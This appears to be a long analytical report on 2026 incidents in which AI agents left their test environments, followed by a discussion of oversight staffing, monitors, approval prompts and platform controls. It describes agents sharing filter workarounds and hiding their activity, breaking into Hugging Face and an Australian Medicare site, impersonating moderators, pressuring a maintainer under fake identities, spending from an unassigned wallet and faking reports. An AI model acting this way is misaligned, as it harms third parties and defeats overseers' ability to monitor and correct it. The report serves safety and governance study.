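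The agents were taking a timed test and left one another answers. One of the backup pages concerned construction wages, and related messages on other sites concerned cancer in Iowa. These topics fit a test of web research much better than a test of hacking ability, which Ars Technica thought it probably was. AI companies usually explain such behaviour by saying they were testing how well the model could hack, but Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the wiki suggests the behaviour may not be confined to hacking tests.

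The agents also shared ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. One message described a flaw in the company's internet filter that let agents send requests it was supposed to block. Once one agent had found the flaw, every agent that read the message could use it. In other messages, they discussed attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators. Olejnik considers the efforts to tamper with the site a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputes this.

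About half the names suggested a connection with OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen a name like "OpenAIResearcher". The server logs were better evidence, since much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to outside websites. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had regarded the episode as similar to misbehaviour it had already made public.

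It is still unclear how the agents found this wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught them about it. If agents that used the wiki got better scores, training would have reinforced the behavior that led them there, and later agents might have started out knowing where to look. In that case, agents that never ran at the same time would still have been connected through the model, and blocking the site would not have removed their tendency to look for similar sites.

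Only text left OpenAI's test environment. Nothing suggests that any agent copied itself to another computer, as agents do in the loss of control that Anthony Aguirre described. The damage was also small. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, told Reuters that its operator had spent hours cleaning up.

### What volunteers found on other sites

Within days, other people had found what looked like the same agents elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, collected findings from six investigators or groups, all of whom put the number of other sites above ten. One investigator counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The lists overlap, so the counts can't be added together. Volunteers were still finding new sites on 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

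The table includes details from *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) and a later discovery by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes the Wikimedia case.

| Site | Reported activity | Who attributes it to OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 15,000 to 18,000 messages | Confirmed by OpenAI |
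| A school chemistry wiki | Nearly 30 edits from May to July, with links to help other agents | Unconfirmed; investigators only |
| Text-sharing sites | More than 100 messages about a task on cancer in Iowa | Unconfirmed; investigators only |
| Vanderbilt University's link shortener | Tens of thousands of requests, which left database queries in a public log | Unconfirmed; the university did not respond |
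| University of Toronto's link shortener | Messages between agents | Unconfirmed; the university was looking into it |
| An FBI site for crime statistics | Queries using access keys that other people had left exposed | Unconfirmed; one researcher |
| Wikimedia's sites | Edits, an attack on a note-taking tool and millions of requests | Wikimedia |

Reuters could not verify each claim, and OpenAI did not directly answer questions about how many sites its agents had used. The investigators mostly looked for text or usernames that also appeared on the German wiki. A long identical string posted on both sites at about the same time is good evidence of a connection. An address in Microsoft's cloud is much weaker evidence, because many other companies use it.

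The FBI case was less serious than it sounds. The site publishes crime figures, and the researchers said the agents had only got around its restrictions on automated visitors. But one of the keys ended up in Vanderbilt's public log, where anyone could have copied it.

Volunteers can find such activity only where a site keeps a public record, as wikis do. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx told Reuters.

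### Invented people in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in its own tests on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated networks in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI isolated the agents from its other systems but left the internet open so that they could download tools. It also turned off the developers' misuse filters so that it could measure the models' full capabilities.

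An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

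The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says some of the agents' actions had limited effects outside the test. It adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

AISI accurately emphasises that no agent escaped its sandbox, since the agents were allowed to use the internet and none tried to break into the institute's other systems. But the sandbox did not protect the maintainer. In February, the sandbox around MJ Rathbun had likewise protected the agent's operator but not the developer the agent attacked.

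AISI had not connected the agents to one another, but one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other models took none in their 44 runs. But most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, so the 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions in a test where agents cannot find one another's work.

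The cause is only partly clear. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The Hugging Face attack also involved impossible tasks. But in other AISI runs, the agent had everything it needed and still acted this way. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that the people were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

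AISI already used finer-grained limits on internet access in its other tests. It is now adding such limits to its simulated networks and will require a reason for any internet access.

### A question about spending on medicines

The agent that broke into the Australian website was researching public spending on medicines, not taking a hacking test. According to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, the OpenAI agent got past repeated blocks on the Medicare statistics site, which publishes figures from the national health insurance scheme, on 18 June. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting in *The Guardian*, adds that the agent had found a way to run its own instructions on the server through the public part of the site, without a password.

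A sandbox that allows live web research cannot easily prevent this, because the agent needs to open government websites to do its job. A filter that blocked the whole site would also block the public figures. Protection therefore depends on the website's own security and on whether the agent stops when a site refuses it access.

The damage appears to have been limited. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, described three other government systems as potentially compromised. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August while reviewing old test activity, and told the government in September.

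A single agent seems to have done this, so an agent can break into a government server without a swarm, a shared channel or a message from anyone else.

### Nineteen cases and no total

OpenAI calls such behaviour misalignment, meaning that a model did something its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026. Most of them dated from May or June. AISI's 19 actions are a separate count.

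Some agents affected outside systems or property during tests. One model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Both models had questioned whether to go ahead.

Not all of the 19 cases are escapes. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes the first six, which included attempts to hide mistakes and make up data. An agent can do both without accessing anyone else's computer. In the most recent case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit false reports.

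The full number is probably higher than 19. Sam Altman said on 6 October that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, though none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all its training and evaluation runs, so it will notice more incidents, and the count could rise even if agents behave better.

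OpenAI has not published the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which is also needed to work out how common the behaviour is. The 19 cases would mean that about one run in a thousand went wrong if there were 20,000 runs, but about one in a million if there were 20 million. These rates assume that each case involved one run, and the German wiki episode shows that a single case can involve a great many. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but a rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents alone.

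OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. That should prevent a repeat of the wiki and Medicare incidents in its own tests. OpenAI cannot block access for products such as Dots, which need the live internet to be useful.

### Cheating is not the same as escaping

Even a low rate of cheating adds up when a company runs many agents. If agents cheated in 0.8% of their runs, 10,000 runs would include 80 cases.

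These would not be 80 escapes, because an agent that edits a test so that its program passes has cheated without leaving its sandbox. An agent can also reach an off-limits system without cheating on a test, for instance while researching medicine prices. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* notes that AISI recently found cheating in every leading model it had tested for cheating, but that does not mean every model had left its sandbox.

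Cheating is still relevant, because agents reached the German wiki and Hugging Face's servers while looking for answers they were not supposed to have. To do this, an agent has to find a connection that the testers left open. If one cheating agent in a hundred found one, 80 cheats would produce 0.8 escapes on average. Nobody has measured the real proportion, and it would differ between test environments.

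The average escape rate for single agents can also understate the danger when agents can leave each other messages. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 10,000 agents working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and if any did, most likely only one or two would get out. But if the first to succeed can post its method where the others will read it, the rest no longer have to find it themselves.

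## Can people supervise and stop large groups of agents?

Test environments will sometimes fail, so developers also need people who can notice when agents misbehave and stop them. Supervising one agent mostly takes attention, but supervising a thousand takes a staff, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of its size.

### How many reviewers a thousand agents need

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes 200 actions a day, such as running a command or sending an email. A monitoring program flags 0.5% of these 200,000 actions for a person to check, or 1,000 a day. At five minutes each, checking them takes 83 hours a day, which requires about ten reviewers working eight-hour days. If the agents also run at weekends, the company needs about 15 reviewers working 40-hour weeks.

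The number of reviewers rises in proportion to the flagging rate, but the number of harmful actions they see does not. The table assumes that 20 of the day's actions are harmful and that the monitor flags the most suspicious actions first. The figures in the last column are also assumptions.

| Share of actions flagged | Alerts a day | Hours of review | Reviewers | Harmful actions flagged, out of 20 |
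|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 83 | 10 | 16 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 833 | 104 | 19 |
| 100% | 200,000 | 16,667 | 2,083 | 20 |

Raising the rate from 0.05% to 0.5% takes nine more reviewers and finds six more harmful actions. Raising it to 5% takes another 94 reviewers and finds only three more. A company therefore has a strong financial reason to keep the rate low, but at 0.05% half of the harmful actions go ahead without review.

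Flagging more actions can make the agents less safe, because reviewers get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that it is safest to escalate only some actions. Suppose that when the company flags 0.5% of actions, its ten reviewers have five minutes per alert and recognise 90% of the harmful actions they see. They catch about 14 of the 20 harmful actions. If the company flags 5% without hiring more reviewers, each alert gets 30 seconds. If the reviewers then recognise only half of the harmful actions they see, they catch nine or ten.

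Daily averages also hide bursts of alerts. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours. If 700 agents each set off one alert at the same time, ten reviewers would need almost six hours to get through them. A monitor that grouped alerts with the same cause could cut this to minutes, but it would not help with coordinated disorder that sets off no alerts, such as a bank run.

### Approving every action

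An operator can have the agent ask permission before each action instead of relying on a monitor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users could avoid the constant prompts. They could run the agent in a sandbox, which was safe but needed new settings for each new ability, or turn off the prompts, which was usually unsafe. Auto mode is a compromise in which a program called a classifier checks whether commands are safe or dangerous.

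In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. Better evidence comes from a test with 1,053 dangerous commands. According to the software site Hyrax, people blocked only 143 of them, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

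At those rates, people reviewing all 200,000 actions in the example would stop about three of the 20 harmful ones, and the classifier would stop about 18. A professional reviewer with five minutes per alert would presumably do better than a programmer trying to finish a job. Unlike tired people, though, the classifier may miss the same kind of command for every user, so an attacker who finds a command that gets through can use it widely.

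Automation saves a lot of work. At ten seconds per approval, an agent that takes 200 actions a day needs 33 minutes of its operator's time. It also has to wait whenever its operator is busy or asleep. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Some of that difference may be because the busiest teams adopted it first.

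Operators can require approval for some actions and let agents take others without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that people should review only the actions that are uncertain or could have a large effect. People can also approve an agent's plan before it starts. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, so they evidently read the plans. They may have rejected many because they wanted a different design, not because they saw a danger.

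A plan also covers only what an agent intends at the start. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found one another after they started work, so a reviewer who read their original plans would probably have seen an ordinary attempt at a hacking test. Plan review is useful only if agents must ask again before doing anything outside the plan, such as using another company's server.

The reviewer also needs to see the action an agent is about to take, not only the agent's description of it. Google DeepMind researchers, whose work the *Singapore Consensus* cites, expect attackers to tire reviewers with repeated requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a "human in the loop" is a solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". Reviewers may also get worse at the job. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*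 (2026) warns that people who come to trust automated output can lose the knowledge they need to check it, and that this can happen unnoticed, long before anything fails.

### Eleven days to an alert

Nobody was approving the actions of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, so the company relied on detecting problems. The table shows the detection record, mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
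|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handle the July outage remain unaware of the message board's significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects scanning of the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared software server crashes, and staff find that someone has gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes hacking tests on 7 July |
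| 8 July | The main activity begins | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it was attacked | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual use of internal accounts | Staff begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI compares evidence with Hugging Face and finds that its agents were probably responsible |
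| 21 July | | OpenAI says so publicly |

The alert came 11 days after the main activity began and eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face. It concerned a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

OpenAI says in its summary of the incident that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It mentions what the internal team saw in late May, but does not say which other signals it means. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signals and failed to act on them.

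The alert on 27 June is the most instructive because the monitor worked and the staff correctly identified what had triggered it, yet they let the test continue. Signs of hacking are easy to dismiss when the agents are taking a hacking test. More reviewers would not have helped, but a rule requiring a pause whenever agents use an unauthorised channel might have.

OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers in charge of the evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it had used its knowledge of the incident to improve them, which makes the test a favourable one. Such monitors may also work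 less well on future models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own store. A pause at 12:33 would have prevented this. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for severe cases.

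### Finding everything that has to stop

OpenAI owned the computers its agents ran on, which should have made the agents easy to stop. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the main model's family had been shut down. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

Stopping the agents also did not remove what they had left behind. They had stored material on the shared server for forging administrator credentials, and on 19 July, agents running on a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access. During the clean-up, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

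OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. A victim can block its attackers' access, but it cannot stop them from attacking another target.

Agents on privately owned computers would be harder to stop. Suppose 10,000 operators each run one OpenClaw agent, and 95% of them switch theirs off within a day of a warning. Any of the 500 agents still running could pass a harmful instruction to new ones. Nobody would have a list of those 500 operators, whereas OpenAI could search its own systems for the version it had missed.

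### The cost of finding out what happened

Investigating what a group of agents did is hard even afterwards, though it should be easier than supervising the group live because nobody has to make decisions within minutes. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of which were several million tokens long. If each were only one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them.

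In their six days at OpenAI, the investigators therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, often through agents that directed other agents. They used $400,000 worth of free access, or roughly $300 per transcript, and OpenAI let them use the model faster than its normal limits allow. An outside investigator without the developer's help would need a large budget as well as access to the records.

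The investigators could not fully check the results. They tried to verify samples, but a message or piece of reasoning often made little sense without a lot of surrounding text. The model's reports were long and hard to follow, and often did not highlight the most important findings. Better instructions helped somewhat, but the investigators still thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes.

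Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, who semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

Random checks can limit the risk of ordinary mistakes. If a person thoroughly checks 100 findings picked at random and all are correct, the error rate is probably below 3%. Random checks are much less useful against deliberate deception. If a model misreported one crucial transcript out of 1,300, a random sample of 100 would have less than an 8% chance of including it.

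### Is ten agents the limit?

Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, thinks even a group of people could fully keep track of only "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, so he argues that large swarms should be outlawed.

He does not say how he arrived at ten, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. If ten agents each take 200 actions a day, one person working eight hours has about 14 seconds per action, which is enough for a glance. Programmers' experience also fits. VirtusLab's *Span of control = how many agents you can effectively supervise* reports that the engineer Addy Osmani runs five to ten agents at once and finds he can manage about five at most.

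The clearest counterexample is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, in which staff directed about 10,000 agents at once and got a correct proof. Apart from setting the problem, the staff mostly reassigned agents and passed ideas between groups. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, the management researcher Mollick (2026) calls this structure "remarkably thin" and asks how a human manager could have decided which of the 2.7 million messages mattered.

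The staff did not need to decide that, because a computer could check the finished proof. So people can direct far more agents than they can follow if they have a reliable way to judge the result, but few jobs have one. For example, no program can prove that an agent negotiated a contract or answered a customer's complaint correctly.

Checking the result also does not reveal how the agents got it. A correct proof would look the same even if some of the agents had broken into a server along the way. To review just 0.5% of the agents' messages at five minutes each, OpenAI would have needed about 13 reviewers on duty throughout the 88 hours. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents the whole time, but gives no details.

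Davenport also objects to having agents monitor one another. Google DeepMind researchers propose this but admit that they have not solved how to do it. His distrust is reasonable after an investigation in which investigators could not rule out deception by their own AI assistant. But people could not have read the transcripts without such help, and in the Claude Code test a program caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It is more practical for people to check a sample of the AI monitor's decisions and make the most serious decisions themselves.

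A legal limit on swarms would also be hard to define. In July, some agents that OpenAI had launched to work alone formed a swarm. A user can exceed a limit without meaning to. Mollick described three teams to Codex in a few sentences, and it started thirteen agents. A limit of ten agents per person would still allow very large networks, since the roughly 17,000 owners on Moltbook could have run 170,000 agents between them.

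## What an agent platform can build in: identity, permissions, records and shutdown

Every account and post on an agent platform passes through the platform's servers, so the platform's owner can set limits that no single operator could. Researchers had worked out many of these limits before Moltbook existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed agent identifiers, which are labels on an agent's messages or purchases that show an AI is involved and sometimes which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) argued for identifying particular instances, since two copies of one model may work for different people. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) made identifiers part of a larger plan and compared agents to drivers, whose training makes roads safer but doesn't remove the need for traffic lights and speed cameras.

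A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that it was too early to know whether such systems would work at scale. Standards bodies have since begun to write the technical rules. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at NIST, the US standards agency, to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

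### An identity tied to someone responsible

A platform can tie an agent to its operator by confirming who the operator is and then linking that identity to the agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to number plates and vehicle registers. The platform or a trusted intermediary can keep the operator's name private and release it only for a good reason, such as a court case. In the MJ Rathbun case, a linked identity would have let the services the agent used contact its anonymous operator at once.

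A name alone is weak proof of an agent's identity. For example, one of OpenAI's agents posted under another's name in July. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, would give each agent exactly one identifier and a credential to prove the identifier is its own. The agent's program signs requests with a private key, and other services check the signature with the matching public key. Credentials should expire quickly. The language model must never have access to them, so that a prompt injection cannot trick it into revealing them.

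If Moltbook's exposed database had held only public keys, a thief who copied them all could not have used them to post as any of the agents. Outsiders could still have altered posts directly, though.

An IETF working group has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft as the basis for its own. A related IETF draft (2026) would require that an agent's identifier never change or pass to another agent. Otherwise, a new agent could inherit an old one's good reputation.

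Identity checks do little about an agent that breaks in, because it will not present its own identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace such agents without registering everyone in advance. An investigator puts distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent's model searches its records for that text. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost every time when nobody was trying to evade them. Other canaries rely on meaning instead of exact wording, so they still work when the text is paraphrased. Hugging Face could have planted a canary to learn whose agents were attacking it in July, then asked the leading AI companies to search for it. The method would fail if the attacker ran an open model on a private computer, because no company would have the records.

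### Proof that an account is an agent

To keep people from posing as agents, a platform could give every new account a puzzle that software can solve in a second but a person cannot. That would stop someone typing by hand, but not someone with a chatbot's help, such as the Wired reporter who joined Moltbook.

Kasselman and colleagues describe a stronger check, in which the service that issues credentials first examines the agent's software and the computer it runs on, sometimes with evidence from a security chip. This could show that an account runs an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, but not that the agent chose its own words, because an operator can tell a genuine agent to publish a prepared text. The check would help researchers exclude hand-typed posts, but a platform trying to prevent fraud gains more from knowing who is responsible, since a scam does the same damage whether a person or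 an agent wrote it.

### Limits on accounts and posts

Wiz found about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agents. If the site had limited each verified person to five agents, those people could have registered at most 85,000, less than 6% of the actual number. Registering 1.5 million would have taken 300,000 verified people.

| Agents allowed per person | Most accounts 17,000 people could have | People needed to run 1,000 accounts |
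|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 85,000 | 200 |
| 20 | 340,000 | 50 |

The limit is weak if one person can easily pass verification many times. Moltbook asked only for a tweet, so anyone with 200 spare Twitter accounts could still have run 1,000 agents. Phone numbers and payment cards are harder to collect in bulk, though a determined fraudster can buy them.

A limit on the number of accounts per person also doesn't restrict how much each account posts. The four accounts that Ning Li attributed to one person would have been allowed under a limit of five, and they wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all in one day. If Moltbook had limited each person to 50 comments a day, writing that many would have taken more than seven years, compared with less than two if the limit had applied to each account.

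Agents can work together usefully without a high message limit. OpenAI's agents averaged about three messages an hour each while working on the Navier–Stokes equations.

Posting limits are weaker against planted instructions, because one post can reach thousands of readers. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injections in the site's first 72 hours. Researchers traced most of the injection activity they saw to a single actor, so suspending that actor's accounts would have done more than limiting how often everyone could post.

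### Permissions no wider than the task

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent has only the access its task requires. The usual tool is OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password. An agent booking travel might receive a token, or temporary pass, that lets it read its user's calendar for an hour but gives it no access to the user's email. Kasselman and colleagues also describe tokens that work for only one transaction, so someone who stole the token for a $40 payment could not use it to pay $4,000.

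Many operators instead share their own passwords with agents. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that services then struggle to tell the agent from the person, and nobody can determine afterwards which of them acted. The password also lets the agent do everything its owner can. Jarvis, the laboratory agent that gave away bank details, could read a whole mailbox and write to anyone. If it could have messaged only its owner, the details would have stayed private even though the request fooled it.

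Narrower permissions might also have prevented the worst incident in the British government's tests. The agents needed to download tools from the internet, but they could also open accounts and submit code to strangers' projects. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes the problem as access broader than the agents' intended authority.

But a personal agent is useful largely because it has broad access. In *Agents run amok*, Kirk (2026) quotes the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who calls breaking the rule of least privilege "the agent's entire value proposition". Kirk, who works for Okta, which sells software for managing such access, recommends temporary, narrow tokens. Those would limit the damage, but an agent that can only read a calendar cannot rebook a cancelled trip. NIST adds that an agent with tight limits may still find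 and use forgotten credentials, as OpenAI's agents did with the Hugging Face logins users had left online.

Moltbook can restrict what an agent does on Moltbook but not what it does with the files and programs on the operator's computer, so the harness has to enforce those limits. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports on one product for this, Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which controls an agent's identity and access while it runs and can add hardware-based monitoring.

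### Reviewing skills

A marketplace such as ClawHub could hold back each new skill until a program has scanned it and a person has read it. It could then lock the approved version so that the author cannot replace the file without being noticed. These measures would probably have caught many of the skills that installed malware.

Download counts are a poor substitute for review. O'Reilly published a harmless skill on ClawHub that contacted a server he controlled, and he then inflated its download count. Many users installed it, and he could have used it to steal their data.

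Reviewing a marketplace of 5,000 skills at 20 minutes each would take one full-time reviewer about ten months, and every update would add more work. A skill can also pass review and fetch harmful instructions later. Moltbook's own skill told agents to download fresh instructions every few hours, so approving the original file would have given little protection. Reviewers would have to forbid such downloads or check each new version before agents could load it.

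A seal of approval may even attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one. Dishonest skill authors would have the same incentive to obtain a badge.

### Records that outlast the agent

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the customer ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The customer cannot tell which agent made the mistake. The paper proposes that each participant record its own part and pass a shared identifier along with the request. An auditor could then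 join the records and find the step at which the requirement for a cheap flight was lost.

They recommend keeping the records separate from the agents, because an outsider has no reason to trust an agent's account of itself. The faked results in the July transcripts support this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for records of the whole chain of actions and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires them.

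Kasselman and colleagues would also require records that reveal tampering. One common method adds to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. If Moltbook had done this and regularly published the latest code elsewhere, researchers could have checked whether anyone had rewritten the famous early posts while the database was open. The codes would not have shown whether someone had used a stolen key to make a new post.

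These records mainly help after the damage is done. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat using their system for live intervention as out of scope. Progress towards a standard has also been slow. In July 2026 the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a meeting to set up a working group, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), although a session on the subject took place at a later IETF meeting in San Francisco.

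### Pausing one agent or a whole channel

A platform can pause one agent by cancelling its credential and notifying the services that accept it. Kasselman and colleagues would require services to cut off access without undue delay after receiving such a notice. Short-lived credentials limit how long the agent keeps access at a service that misses the notice. If a credential lasts 15 minutes and the platform stops renewing it, the agent loses access within that time.

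Chan and colleagues suggest separating agents' traffic from people's so that the agents' whole channel can be paused. A shop or payment service could then block agents while a harmful instruction was spreading and continue to serve human customers. Some agents would probably use the human channel anyway, so a service might offer agents faster access through their own.

In the earlier example of a planted post that 8% of readers obey, pausing the channel after five hours would keep the number of affected agents near 290. Without a pause, the number would be more than 32,000 five hours later. But the affected agents might still have the instruction in their memory files, so the outbreak could resume as soon as the channel reopened. Before reopening it, the platform would have to delete the posts and persuade operators to clean their agents' files.

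### Automatic pauses in stock markets

Stock exchanges have automatic pauses because prices can collapse before people understand why. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic five-second halt in trading of a major futures contract gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. That June, US regulators approved five-minute pauses for individual stocks whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

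The system that replaced this one keeps trades within a band around a stock's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The whole US market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and stops again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes until the next day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

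An agent platform could similarly, for example, pause posting for 15 minutes in any section where more than half of the past hour's posts follow one template. On 9 February 2026, when 96% of Moltbook's posts were token-minting messages, this rule would have paused posting in the affected sections within about an hour.

But exchanges can monitor prices, while no single number measures harm among agents. A thousand similar posts could be spam or a useful warning.

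US exchanges also pause together, so traders cannot move to another exchange, but agents shut out of Moltbook could continue by email or on a wiki. Traders can use a pause to reconsider. An agent that returns to the same posts with the same instructions will probably do the same thing again, so a pause helps only if someone uses the time to change what the agents will read or can do.

Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual stocks and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to work out what many funds were worth. An attacker could flood a section of an agent platform to trigger a pause and silence everyone else. To make that harder, the platform could first stop only the repeated messages and the accounts that sent them.

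### Privacy, hobbyists and large companies

Identity checks can expose the people who use agents. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. This request reveals much more than a list of visited airline websites would. If every service saw the same identifier, companies could combine such requests into a detailed picture of a person's life.

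A platform can reduce this risk by having an outside service confirm only that a real person is responsible and has not reached the limit of five agents. The person could have a different identifier on each platform, which the outside service would link only for an authorised investigation. Moltbook's open database exposed almost 35,000 owners' email addresses, which is a good reason to keep identity documents off the platform itself. However, separate identifiers make it slower to trace an agent that causes harm on several sites.

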